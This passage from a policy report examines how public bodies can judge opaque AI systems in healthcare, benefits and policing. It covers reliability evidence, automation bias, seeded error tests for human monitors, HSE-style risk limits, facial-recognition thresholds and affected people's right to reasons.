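| **Counter-evidence** | The system missed 22% of cancers on make B, so something about the scanner affects it, and an update to make A could do the same |
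| **Response** | The software rejects images from make B and from any updated scanner until the hospital has tested it again |
| **Remaining doubt** | Nobody will know the number of interval cancers for two years |

Counter-evidence is the part officials are most likely to leave out, because the team that writes the case usually wants the system. An independent reviewer should look for it separately. Littlewood and Strigini warn that people often combine different kinds of evidence in an informal and unconvincing way. One remedy is for the team to state its confidence in each step. Suppose it is 95% confident in the test result and 90% confident that the test cases resemble real use. If the two doubts are unrelated, it can be only about 86% confident that both hold.

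*Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* treats test results as insufficient by themselves. It argues that a decision nobody can explain or interpret "can't be trusted or fixed". It asks for less in settings such as medicine, where teams may be unable to explain a decision but should be able to interpret what the model might be doing. A hospital could perhaps meet that standard with a heat map, if the map passed the tests for faithfulness. The objection is stronger about fixing decisions than about trusting them, as Waymo's repeated trouble with construction zones suggests.

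### When test results are enough

Reliability evidence can justify using a system without an explanation if it meets five conditions:

- People can find out whether an output was right without relying on the system or on the kind of judgement that trained it.
- The tests cover the people, places and equipment that the system will meet, with enough cases of each to show the failure rate that officials have agreed to tolerate.
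- If errors could do serious harm, a trial has compared outcomes with and without the system.
- The version in use is the one that passed the tests, and it stops when conditions move outside those tested.
- The body will learn about errors soon enough to limit the damage.

The pensions office could meet these conditions. A living person whose pension stops will usually complain within weeks, and the office can easily confirm that she is alive. It could write to each person's address before stopping payments, which would catch many errors before they did harm. It would also need to include many people who share names in its 30,000 test cases.

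The hospital could meet them for make A scanners once its pilot succeeds. Its case would be stronger if it bought the product tested in MASAI and used it in the same way. MASAI would be much weaker evidence for a different product.

The fraud model fails on the first condition. Random checks would let the benefits office learn about the claims it now ignores, but they would not solve the problem of construct validity, since investigators would still be judging what claimants intended. If the office used the model only to ask for corrections, it could test the flags against tax and bank records instead.

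## Whether trained people catch the errors

When testing leaves doubts about an opaque system, most rules rely on a person to catch its mistakes. In the hospital this would be a radiologist, and in the benefits office a caseworker who reviews each flagged claim before anyone starts a fraud check. The main worry is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

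### What a monitor needs

To catch errors, a monitor usually needs information that the system lacks. Suppose a model flags a claim because the declared income differs from the tax record. A caseworker who sees only the score and the two figures has no grounds to disagree. If she can also read a letter in which the employer admits reporting the wrong pay, she can see the flag is a mistake.

The reviewer needs time to read the letter, enough skill to recognize an honest discrepancy, and the authority to cancel the check herself. At 20 minutes each, the office's 2,000 flags would take about 670 hours a year, less than half of one person's job. Reviewing all 100,000 claims at that pace would take about 20 people.

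Finally, overriding the system must not be harder or riskier for her than agreeing with it. If she can accept a flag with one click but has to write a report to reject it, and will be blamed if the claim turns out to be fraudulent, she will probably accept it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on doctors who use AI, notes that they may be liable for following a wrong recommendation or for rejecting a right one. A public body could make the two choices more equal by asking for a short reason for either.

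### What European and American rules require

The European Commission's *Article 14*, a page in its online guide to the AI Act, gives the current text on human oversight. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, monitors must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
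- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system safely.

The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. But EU or national lawmakers can drop this requirement if they consider it disproportionate for policing, migration, border control or asylum, where a false match can do great harm.

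Article 14 covers monitors' skill and their power to override the system, but not how much time they get or what happens to those who override often. It also sets no minimum share of errors that they must catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that "effective" oversight is hard to define and that testing for compliance will probably be complex.

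The European Union has also relaxed a more general duty to train staff. Article 4 of the AI Act used to require providers and deployers of any AI system to ensure the AI literacy of their staff. Under the July 2026 amendment, they only have to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The stated reasons were that a strict duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller companies. A benefits office could now comply by running a suitable course, even if some caseworkers learned little from it. When the postponed rules for high-risk systems take effect, Article 26 will separately require deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

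The American rules for federal agencies are more specific about training. The Executive Office of the President requires periodic training and assessment for people who operate high-impact systems, and says the training should cover the particular system and how the agency uses it. Each agency decides how often to train people and what counts as passing.

### How much error a monitor removes

Let e be the share of a system's outputs that are wrong, c the share of those errors that the monitor corrects, and w the share of correct outputs that she wrongly overturns. The error rate after her review is

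e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w.

Suppose a system is wrong 2% of the time, and the person monitoring it catches half of its errors but overturns 1% of its correct outputs. The error rate after review is 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.01, or 1.98%. In 10,000 outputs, the monitor corrects 100 errors and introduces 98 new ones, which reduces the total from 200 to 198.

A monitor reduces the total only if c is more than (1 − e)/e times w. That multiple is 49 for a system that is wrong 2% of the time, but only 4 for one that is wrong 20% of the time. Human review therefore improves a poor system more than a good one. People also tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, which makes a good system even harder to improve.

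The total can mislead if some errors matter more than others. If the 100 corrected errors were missed cancers and the 98 new ones were healthy patients called back for another scan, the monitor would be well worth having.

At the benefits office, by contrast, 1,400 of the 2,000 flags lead to needless checks, so a caseworker has many mistakes to find. If she cancelled half of the needless checks and a tenth of the justified ones, she would spare 700 people a needless check and let 60 frauds through. But she would catch none of the fraud that the model missed, because she never sees the other 98,000 claims.

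### Experiments with wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists used a standard scale to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each image came with a rating supposedly from an AI system. The first ten of these ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

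| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong. These figures don't show how often radiologists would catch errors in a real screening programme, because the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of a system in clinical use, and no patient would suffer from a careless reading. Every image also came with a suggestion, so the gap between the columns includes both the help from correct advice and the harm from wrong advice.

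In a smaller study reported by Sánchez, ten NHS breast-screening readers examined the same 60 cases with and without AI. Of the cancers the AI missed, the median reader found 71% when working alone and 39% when using the AI. A hospital that measured its radiologists' skill before installing a system could therefore overestimate how many of the system's misses they would catch. The study included an unusually large share of cases that the AI got wrong, so the effect in ordinary work may be smaller.

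Very experienced readers were misled less than inexperienced ones by an AI's false alarms in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, which tested nine readers on brain scans. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the scans on which the AI raised a false alarm as unremarkable when they read them without the AI, but only 23% when they read them with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. Each group made only 30 such readings, so this is weak evidence that false alarms don't affect experts.

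### Whether people and AI do better together

The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues covers the same question more broadly, using 370 results. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after getting the AI's input, which is how most public bodies use a monitor. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23 standard deviations.

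The result depended on who was better to begin with. When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both. When the AI was more accurate, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own. One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

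Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This is a problem for public bodies, which often buy a system because it is more accurate than their staff. In such cases a monitor would probably lower the system's average accuracy, though the result should still be better than staff working alone. A body might still want a monitor if she prevented the worst errors, which may not show up in an average.

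Sánchez describes a trial with a similar result, in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. The median score was 76% for those who could consult GPT-4 and 74% for those who could not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Newer models have replaced it, but a better model would not necessarily help doctors more if they cannot tell which of its answers to accept.

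Sánchez contrasts this with screening and colonoscopy, where trials have found that doctors do better with AI. There the system marks a spot that the doctor can quickly recheck, whereas checking a written diagnosis takes nearly as much reasoning as making one. This explanation is untested, but it suggests that a benefits system should point the caseworker to the two figures that don't match instead of giving her a score for the whole claim.

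### Overseers and discrimination

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would stop a discriminatory system (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose which person in each pair to hire or lend to. Some participants had no AI, some had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and some had a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind they had and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

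Participants followed the generic AI and the fair AI equally often. Without AI they tended to favour women, but with the generic AI they discriminated against women and Italians. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias, partly because participants overrode it to suit their own preferences.

Even when the AI's grades strongly favoured one applicant, participants chose that person only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. The generic AI's bias still affected their choices, so frequent overriding is poor evidence that monitors are correcting the right cases.

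The experiment may understate what overseers could do if preventing discrimination were their job. Participants earned more when the chosen applicants performed better, so they had a reason to use whatever predicted performance. In later interviews, participants said they would put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. A benefits office that wants caseworkers to challenge unfair flags should therefore make this an explicit part of their job and not judge them solely on how much fraud they find.

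### Call screeners who overrode wrong scores

The best-known evidence on the other side is *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), a study of a working child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call screeners there use a risk score based on official records to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault had caused the scoring tool to show wrong scores for some families, and the researchers could work out the correct scores.

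Screeners changed their decisions after the county introduced the tool, so they were not ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They knew what the caller had said, which the tool did not take into account. This evidence covers only one county and one kind of fault, and screeners may not have caught most of the wrong scores. It does show that experienced staff with their own information can resist a faulty system in real work.

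Green reviewed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. He found that they generally expect people to judge the quality of an algorithm's advice and correct its mistakes, although research suggests that people cannot do this reliably. He therefore argues that agencies should show that oversight works before they rely on it.

Defenders of oversight can plausibly reply that most of the failures occurred when monitors lacked something a public body could provide. The radiologists in the mammography experiment had no second source of information, and the overseers in the Joint Research Centre's study never learned whether their choices were right. Better design and training could supply that information and feedback. But defenders who make this reply concede Green's main point about policies that require a monitor without providing these things.

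Design and training also cannot help people catch errors that are visible only across many cases. Doctors who used Epic's sepsis warning system saw its alerts one patient at a time, so they had no way to tell that it was missing two-thirds of patients with sepsis.

### Which training helps, and for how long

General teaching about AI does not seem to be enough for people to catch its errors. Sánchez describes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked on six written cases and could consult a language model. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted serious errors in the model's advice on three of the cases, and those physicians reasoned less accurately than the others. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the problem, but it did not prevent it.

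Practice with feedback is more promising. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' results. In the typical study, people saw about 30 cases in one session and never found out which answers were right. Only ten of the papers included such feedback.

| | No feedback | Feedback |
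|---|---|---|
| All studies | −0.17 | +0.12 |
| Studies in which the AI gave explanations | −0.31 | +0.30 |

The figures compare people and AI together with the better of the two alone, in standard deviations. Feedback made the clearest difference when the AI also gave explanations, perhaps because feedback let people learn which explanations to distrust. No study had compared the same task with and without feedback, so something else about these experiments could account for the better results.

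Most of these experiments took a single session, so they cannot show whether the benefit lasts a month or a year. A public body that trains its monitors this way would have to test them again later to find out.

Feedback is also easier to provide in some services than in others. The hospital can send radiologists biopsy results within weeks. The benefits office can tell caseworkers what investigators concluded, but this teaches caseworkers to agree with the investigators, who may be wrong about what a claimant intended.

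### Losing the skill to check

Regular use of a system may weaken the skills people need to check it. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, summarised by Sánchez, compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced AI that highlights possible adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these procedures before the change (226 of 795) and 22.4% after it (145 of 648).

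The 19 doctors were all experienced, so inexperience does not explain the fall. But this was not a randomised trial, so different patients or a seasonal change could have contributed. Three months is also too short to show whether the loss lasts. In a separate trial, the same kind of AI raised detection from 40.4% to 54.8%, so patients might still gain overall as long as the AI is working.

The loss would matter most when the system stopped. A hospital that uses a circuit breaker plans to hand the work back to its radiologists, but its estimate of how many cancers they would then miss probably dates from before they used the system. It could keep the estimate current by having every radiologist read some images without AI each month.

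### Seeded error tests

Airports measure how well screeners catch rare threats by using software that inserts images of fake guns, knives or bombs into X-rays of real luggage. The software records whether the screener notices, then tells them the threat was fake, so the test also provides feedback. A public body can run a similar test, called a seeded error test, by inserting known wrong outputs into real work and measuring how many the monitors catch.

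The hospital could take old images of confirmed cancers, mark them as clear, and mix them with new ones. The benefits office could create a flagged claim whose file contains a letter that fully explains the mismatch. Staff should know that some cases are tests, but not which ones. The software must remove each test case before it affects a real patient or payment.

If monitors catch a share c of n seeded errors, the 95% margin of error is roughly

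1.96 × √[c(1 − c)/n].

With a catch rate of about 50%, this gives:

| Seeded errors | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 25 | ±20 points |
| 100 | ±10 points |
| 400 | ±5 points |

About 100 seeded errors are enough to distinguish a team that catches half from one that catches three-quarters, and 400 give a fairly precise estimate of the catch rate. By the rule of three, a body would need about 60 seeded errors with no misses to be 95% confident that monitors catch more than 95% of errors. These figures hold only if the cases are independent.

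The office also has to measure w, the share of correct outputs that monitors overturn, by including cases that it knows the system got right. It needs many of these cases because most outputs are correct, so a margin of error on w matters more than the same margin on the catch rate. In the earlier example, only 2% of outputs are wrong, so a margin of 10 points on the catch rate changes the remaining error by 0.2 points. If monitors overturned 4 out of 400 correct outputs, the estimate of w would be 1% with a margin of about 1 point, which changes the remaining error by nearly a full point. Reducing that margin to half a point would take about 1,500 correct cases.

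Seeding too many errors can distort the result. If 10,000 outputs contain 200 real errors, adding 100 seeded ones raises the error rate from 2% to about 3% and may make monitors more alert. Seeded errors also cover only the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to plant. In the benefits office, seeding can test whether caseworkers read the file, but not whether they can tell a dishonest claimant from a confused one.

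### Override rates, time and blind review

Many organisations already record how often staff override a system. On its own, this figure reveals little. For a system that is wrong 2% of the time, three very different monitors would have almost the same override rate:

| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct outputs overturned | Override rate | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 100% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
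| Catches half | 50% | 1% | 1.98% | 1.98% |
| Overrides at random | 2% | 2% | 2% | 3.92% |

An override rate becomes useful when the body compares it with known errors. Monitors who override 2% of ordinary outputs and 80% of deliberately planted errors are probably paying attention. If they override 2% of both, they are picking out errors no better than chance. A rate near zero is a warning sign if tests have shown that the system regularly makes mistakes. Sánchez proposes override rates as a safety indicator, but says they still need testing for that purpose.

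The time spent on each case is easy to record and can show that cases are not being reviewed. If a caseworker approves flags in 30 seconds and the files take at least five minutes to read, she cannot be reading them. A long time is weaker evidence that she read the file, since she may have left it open while doing something else.

Blind second review can reveal real errors that nobody thought to plant. The office picks a random sample of finished cases and gives the files to another caseworker, without the score or the first decision. It then investigates the cases where the two decisions differ. Hiding the first decision matters even though a person made it. Sánchez cites an experiment in which wrong advice misled doctors about equally whether they thought it came from a human expert or from AI.

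Some services could have an AI system and a caseworker decide every case separately, with a third person settling disagreements. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses, in which mixed groups of people and AI models did better than either alone because they made different errors. Suppose a system is wrong on 2% of yes-or-no decisions and caseworkers are wrong on 10%. They will disagree on about 1,160 cases in 10,000, and both will be wrong on about 20. If the third person is also wrong 10% of the time, about 136 errors will remain, compared with 200 if the system decides alone. This calculation assumes that their mistakes are unrelated, and the method requires deciding every case twice.

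### Recertifying monitors

A public body could require monitors to pass a seeded test before they start, at regular intervals, and whenever the system changes substantially. It can work out the pass mark from the error rate it will accept after review. Suppose the system is wrong 2% of the time and monitors overturn 0.2% of its correct outputs. To keep the error rate after review to 1%, monitors would need to catch about 60% of the system's errors.

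A short test is too imprecise to judge one person. Someone who catches 60% of errors in the long run could easily score from 8 to 16 out of 20. The office would do better to combine each person's results over several months and use a single low score as a reason for more training. It should also include some cases without the system's output, since the Polish doctors' results fell within three months and a yearly test could miss such a decline for months.

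### Catch rates in live services

Most of the evidence comes from stored images, written cases and invented applicants. The Allegheny study used real decisions, but only because a fault had produced wrong scores. The dispute between Green and the defenders of oversight would be much easier to settle if public services measured, during ordinary work, how many errors their monitors catch and how many correct outputs they overturn.

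A good study would cover several services and include at least 400 seeded errors in each. It would assign staff at random to different kinds of training and test them again after six months and a year. It would report the results for busy and quiet periods separately, because a monitor who does well with 20 files a day may miss much more with 80.

If trained monitors caught most errors and kept doing so, regulators would have good reason to accept human review as a compensating safeguard. If the monitors caught only two errors in ten, as the inexperienced radiologists did in the mammography experiment, officials would have to judge the system almost as if nobody were checking it.

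## How much risk may be accepted, and compared with what

Testing and human review miss some errors, so somebody has to decide how many are too many. AI regulators have mostly avoided setting a numerical limit, but British safety regulators have for decades set limits on the risk of death.

### Three bands of risk

In his 1986 report on the inquiry into Sizewell B, a proposed nuclear power station, Sir Frank Layfield told the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, to publish guidelines on tolerable risk. In its response, HSE recorded his view that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk". HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended the resulting three-band scheme beyond nuclear power.

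| Band | One person's yearly risk of death | What HSE expects |
|---|---|---|
| **Unacceptable** | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them | Reduce the risk or stop, unless there are exceptional reasons to continue |
| **Tolerable** | Between those limits and 1 in a million | Reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable, and review it periodically |
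| **Broadly acceptable** | Below 1 in a million | Usually nothing more, unless a reasonably practicable improvement is available |

An improvement stops being reasonably practicable when its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. A "tolerable" risk is one that society will live with for the sake of some benefit, even if not everyone is happy with it, provided that someone is controlling it properly.

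HSE calls these figures guidelines and admits that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000, the yearly risk of death in construction was about 1 in 21,000, far below the limit for workers. Most of the pressure to improve safety came from the duty to keep reducing the risk. A public body that copied only the upper limit would therefore adopt the least demanding part of the scheme. HSE is now reviewing its guidance for inspectors on that duty, but does not intend to change the principles behind the three bands.

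### Harms without a common unit

The figures cover only deaths, and HSE found no agreed way to weigh even one kind of death against another, such as a child's against an elderly person's. The harm from wrongful arrests and benefit refusals varies much more. Someone arrested may be held for an hour or lose a job, and a family refused benefits may lose £50 or its home.

The UK government's risk toolkit leaves much of the assessment to judgement. For harms that teams cannot quantify, such as a loss of public trust, it advises them to consult experts and "assign a sensible impact score". Its likelihood scale is also too coarse for a service that handles many people, because the lowest score covers everything below 5%. A 1 in 25 chance of wrongful arrest would get the same likelihood score as a 1 in a million chance.

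The structure of HSE's scheme transfers better than its numbers. A benefits office could set separate risk bands for each serious harm. It might treat wrongful refusals that leave someone without money for a month as unacceptable above 1 in 100 claims and broadly acceptable below 1 in 10,000. Between those rates, it would have to adopt every reasonably practicable improvement. Setting the limits would be a political choice, and if Layfield was right about public opinion, claimants should have a say in it. Even with separate bands, the office would still have to decide how many wrongful refusals it should risk to prevent one fraud.

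### Choosing a baseline

Officials can also set a relative limit by comparing the system with something else. In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles that aim to make authorised self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The principles must also aim to make the roads safer than they would be without these vehicles.

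The first standard is stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who drive drunk, exhausted or while looking at their phones. Suppose a town's taxis have four injury crashes per million miles, and half of those crashes happen in the 10% of miles that are driven badly. The other 900,000 miles have two crashes, so the rate for careful driving is about 2.2 per million miles. The operator of a driverless service expects a rate of 3, while fitting the existing taxis with automatic braking would reduce their rate to 2.6.

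A passenger who travels 2,000 miles a year in the driverless taxis has a 0.6% chance of being in a crash that injures someone. If one in 300 of those crashes kills the passenger, the yearly risk of death is 1 in 50,000.

| Baseline | Figure to meet | Verdict on the driverless service |
|---|---|---|
| Current practice | 4 crashes per million miles | Passes |
| Best available simpler system | 2.6 crashes per million miles | Fails |
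| Careful and competent driver | 2.2 crashes per million miles | Fails |
| Absolute limit (HSE's for the public) | 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of death | Passes, but must reduce the risk further where reasonably practicable |

Current practice is usually the easiest baseline to measure, and using it avoids demanding more of software than of people. But it lets a badly run office adopt a poor model. Comparing the system with a simpler one shows whether the public gains anything from using a system that cannot be fully explained. The performance of a competent professional is closest to what an affected person is entitled to expect, but it is hard to measure. In the taxi example, measuring it required someone to decide which miles people had driven badly.

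An absolute limit protects individuals from excessive risk even when everyone else would benefit. HSE therefore describes its upper limit as based mainly on equity and its two lower bands as based mainly on utility. But if the risk from existing staff is already above the limit, rejecting a safer AI system because it is also above the limit would keep the more dangerous service running.

A public body can combine these baselines, as the Act does. It could require any new system to beat current practice, and an opaque one to beat the best simpler system as well. For the most serious harms, it could add an absolute limit that applies to both staff and software.

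### Errors that appeals correct

These comparisons count all the errors a system makes, even those that are later corrected. Suppose a benefits office makes 100,000 decisions with an interpretable model and wrongly refuses 4,000 people. The refusal letter states the rule that decided the claim, so many people can see what went wrong, and appeals correct 60% of the errors, leaving 1,600 people wrongly refused. An opaque model would wrongly refuse only 3,000 people, but they would have little information to use in an appeal. Appeals would correct 20% of the errors, leaving 2,400 people wrongly refused.

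| | Interpretable model | Opaque model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| Corrected on appeal | 2,400 | 600 |
| Never corrected | 1,600 | 2,400 |

The more accurate model leaves 800 more people without money they are owed. If r is the share of its errors that appeals correct, it breaks even when

3,000 × (1 − r) = 1,600,

which gives r ≈ 47%. The office might get there by having a caseworker recheck every refusal, or by giving people counterfactual explanations that it has checked on the model.

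A corrected error still does some harm, because the claimant has to go without money until she wins. Let w be the harm from a corrected error as a fraction of the harm from an uncorrected one. The two models do equal harm when

1,600 + 2,400w = 2,400 + 600w,

or w ≈ 0.44. If appeals take so long that winning one undoes only half the damage, the opaque model is better after all. An office therefore needs to know how long its appeals take as well as how many succeed. It also needs to check a sample of refusals that nobody appealed, or it will not know how many errors it failed to correct.

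### Why opacity may call for a stricter limit

Uncertainty is one reason to set a stricter limit. The hospital described earlier misses 120 cancers a year and expects a new system to miss 100, but the true figure could be as high as 200. The hospital would accept the system if it judged by the best estimate, but would wait for better evidence if it required the top of the range to be below 120. HSE leans towards caution in such cases, and does not treat a lack of certainty as a reason to put off preventive action. The stricter limit should end once local tests have narrowed the range.

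A model can also repeat one error in thousands of cases at once. For major industrial sites, HSE has a separate limit for harm concentrated in one event. It considers an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. Fifty deaths every 5,000 years is an average of one a century, whereas if 10,000 neighbours each faced HSE's individual limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, about one would die every year.

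HSE does not offer this figure for other kinds of risk, but clustering matters in a benefits office too. If a faulty update wrongly refused 5,000 people in a week and they all appealed, a team that hears 100 appeals a week would need almost a year to get through them. A scorecard can also repeat an error, but staff can read the faulty rule and find everyone it affected. With a neural network, they may not know whose claims to reopen.

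Harm may also fall mostly on one group. In the late 1990s, the average yearly risk of death from domestic gas was about 1 in 1.5 million, which is broadly acceptable on HSE's scale. HSE still took enforcement action, because landlords who skipped safety checks were putting their tenants, often young people, at greater risk. A model that wrongly refuses 3% of 100,000 claimants might wrongly refuse 1% of 90,000 people and 21% of the other 10,000. A limit on the overall error rate would allow this, and staff cannot search an opaque model for the rule that causes it. The limit should therefore apply to each group the office can identify.

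### The cost of waiting

Strict limits can also do harm by keeping a better system out of use. HSE points out that electricity kills people every year but saves many more, by powering lights, heating and life-support machines. If the hospital's new system really would miss 20 fewer cancers a year, each year of further testing before it is used would leave 20 more cancers missed, and some of those patients would die as a result.

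Whether a test justifies the harm caused by waiting for its result depends partly on how long it takes. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the system would miss 75 cancers a year and a 20% chance that it would miss 200, an average of 100. The hospital's present arrangement misses 120. If the hospital spent a year testing the system before using it, it would miss 20 more cancers that year, on average, than if it had adopted the system immediately. It would then use the system only if the result was good, so it would expect to miss 84 a year (0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 120) instead of 100. Missing 16 fewer cancers a year would make up for the delay early in the second year after the test.

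A five-year test would result in 100 missed cancers and take more than six years to make up for them. By then, the hospital might well have replaced the system. The argument for testing is even weaker if the hospital could quickly detect a failure in ordinary use, because it could then start using the system at once and stop if necessary.

### The threshold for police face searches

Public bodies sometimes decide how much risk to accept by choosing a technical setting that few outsiders see. British police can compare an image of an unknown suspect, such as a still from a security camera, with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The software scores how similar the faces are and returns those above a threshold as possible matches. Lowering the threshold produces more correct matches but also more false ones, so whoever sets it is deciding how many innocent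 people may come under suspicion.

The National Physical Laboratory tested the software for the Home Office. According to the government's *Summary* (2025), at the setting police used, the software returned the right person in over 99% of searches where that person was in the database. But it was more likely to return wrong matches for some groups "in a limited set of circumstances".

Quinn's *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias* reports a false positive identification rate of 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. This rate is the share of searches that return someone even though the right person is not in the database. A news report in the AI Incident Database attributes such figures to a lower setting, so they may not be the rates in everyday use.

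Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs had known about the bias since September 2024. The chiefs raised the threshold for a possible match, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the change the following month after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The stricter setting had cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. The Home Office reports roughly 25,000 searches a month, so at that rate the number producing a possible match would fall from about 14,000 to about 3,500.

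Those percentages do not show how many of the 10,500 lost leads pointed to the right person. The stricter setting would have left many crimes unsolved if most of them did, but if hardly any did, it would have saved detectives a lot of wasted work and spared innocent people from suspicion. The forces used the old number of leads as their baseline, but only correct leads are useful.

The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026) reports that 74% of 291,341 police searches in the year to March 2026 returned at least one possible match, which suggests that police had not restored the stricter setting. However, an official table, *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025*, gives the threshold for cameras at the port of Holyhead as 0.64.

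The Home Office's main defence is that a trained operator and an investigator check every possible match. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, though nobody knows how many people they questioned by mistake. But police inspectors found in November 2026 that some investigators did not know that a match was intelligence, not evidence, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). In a small number of cases, officers had relied too heavily on the results. A loose threshold is harder to justify when some of the people meant to catch its errors do not know that they must check for them.

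The Home Office has bought new software that it says police can use "at settings with no significant demographic variation", so the choice of threshold will still matter. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) promises an independent body with powers to enforce standards. That body could set a maximum false positive rate for the worst-affected group and require police to publish how many true matches they lose by meeting it. If the maximum were 1 in 1,000, the old software at the tested setting would have met it for white people, but its false positive rate for Black people would have been 55 times the maximum.

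## What reasons the affected person is owed

A limit on the error rate protects claimants as a group, but a refused claimant wants to know about her own case. Suppose the benefits office uses an opaque model to refuse 20,000 claims a year, and tests show that 3,000 of the refusals are wrong. She can learn only that there is a 15% chance her refusal was wrong. That is little use at a tribunal, because it does not show whether the office misread her income, confused her with someone else or applied the wrong rule.

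### What reasons do

Public law often requires officials to give reasons. English common law imposes no general duty to do so, but many statutes require reasons, and so do courts where fairness demands it.

Reasons let a person contest a decision. If a benefits office tells a claimant that her savings of £18,000 exceed the £16,000 limit, she can reply that £5,000 belongs to her sister. A court can also use the reasons to check whether the official applied the right test to the right facts. Having to write reasons also disciplines officials, who may notice while writing that the evidence does not support a refusal.

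Showing the evidence to a judge does not let the affected person answer it. Matevžič (2026), in *Bukla (C-26/25)*, describes Hungarian immigration cases that raise this problem without involving AI. Security agencies declare someone a threat on the basis of classified data, and the immigration authority must follow their opinion. Neither the authority nor the person learns the reasons, even though the person may be the only one who knows that the agencies have mistaken him for someone else. Hungary considers the trial fair because judges can see the file, but Matevžič, whose organisation litigates such cases, objects that the person still cannot challenge the allegations.

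The reasons for a decision connect the facts of the case to a legal test. An account of how a model turned its inputs into an output does not do this by itself. A benefits office could truthfully tell a claimant that her new bank account added 12 points to her score, but no law makes a new bank account a ground for refusing benefits. An accurate account of the model may therefore show that the office had no lawful reason. A caseworker who has examined the claimant's savings can give a good reason without mentioning the model, as long as the savings were the actual reason for the refusal.

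### Rulings that treat opacity as a bar

France's Constitutional Council, which can review laws before they take effect, considered in 2018 a law that let officials base individual decisions solely on an algorithm. Senators objected that a self-learning algorithm can revise its own rules, so officials would not know which rules they had applied. In the Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2018-765 DC* (2018), the Council upheld the law because of the conditions attached to it:

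- The authority must disclose that it used an algorithm and, on request, explain its main features. If it cannot do so without revealing a protected secret, it may not rely solely on the algorithm.
- The person must be able to appeal to the authority, which may not rely solely on the algorithm when it decides the appeal.
- The algorithm may not use sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

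The Conseil constitutionnel added that the authority must control the algorithm well enough to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how it was applied to her. An algorithm that revises its own rules without the authority's approval therefore cannot be the sole basis for a decision. An authority might avoid this ban by freezing its neural network and approving each new version, but the network's results would be no easier to explain in detail, so the duty to explain is probably the bigger obstacle. The limits on sole reliance do not apply if a caseworker makes the decision with the algorithm's help, but the authority must still disclose that it used the algorithm and, on request, explain its main features.

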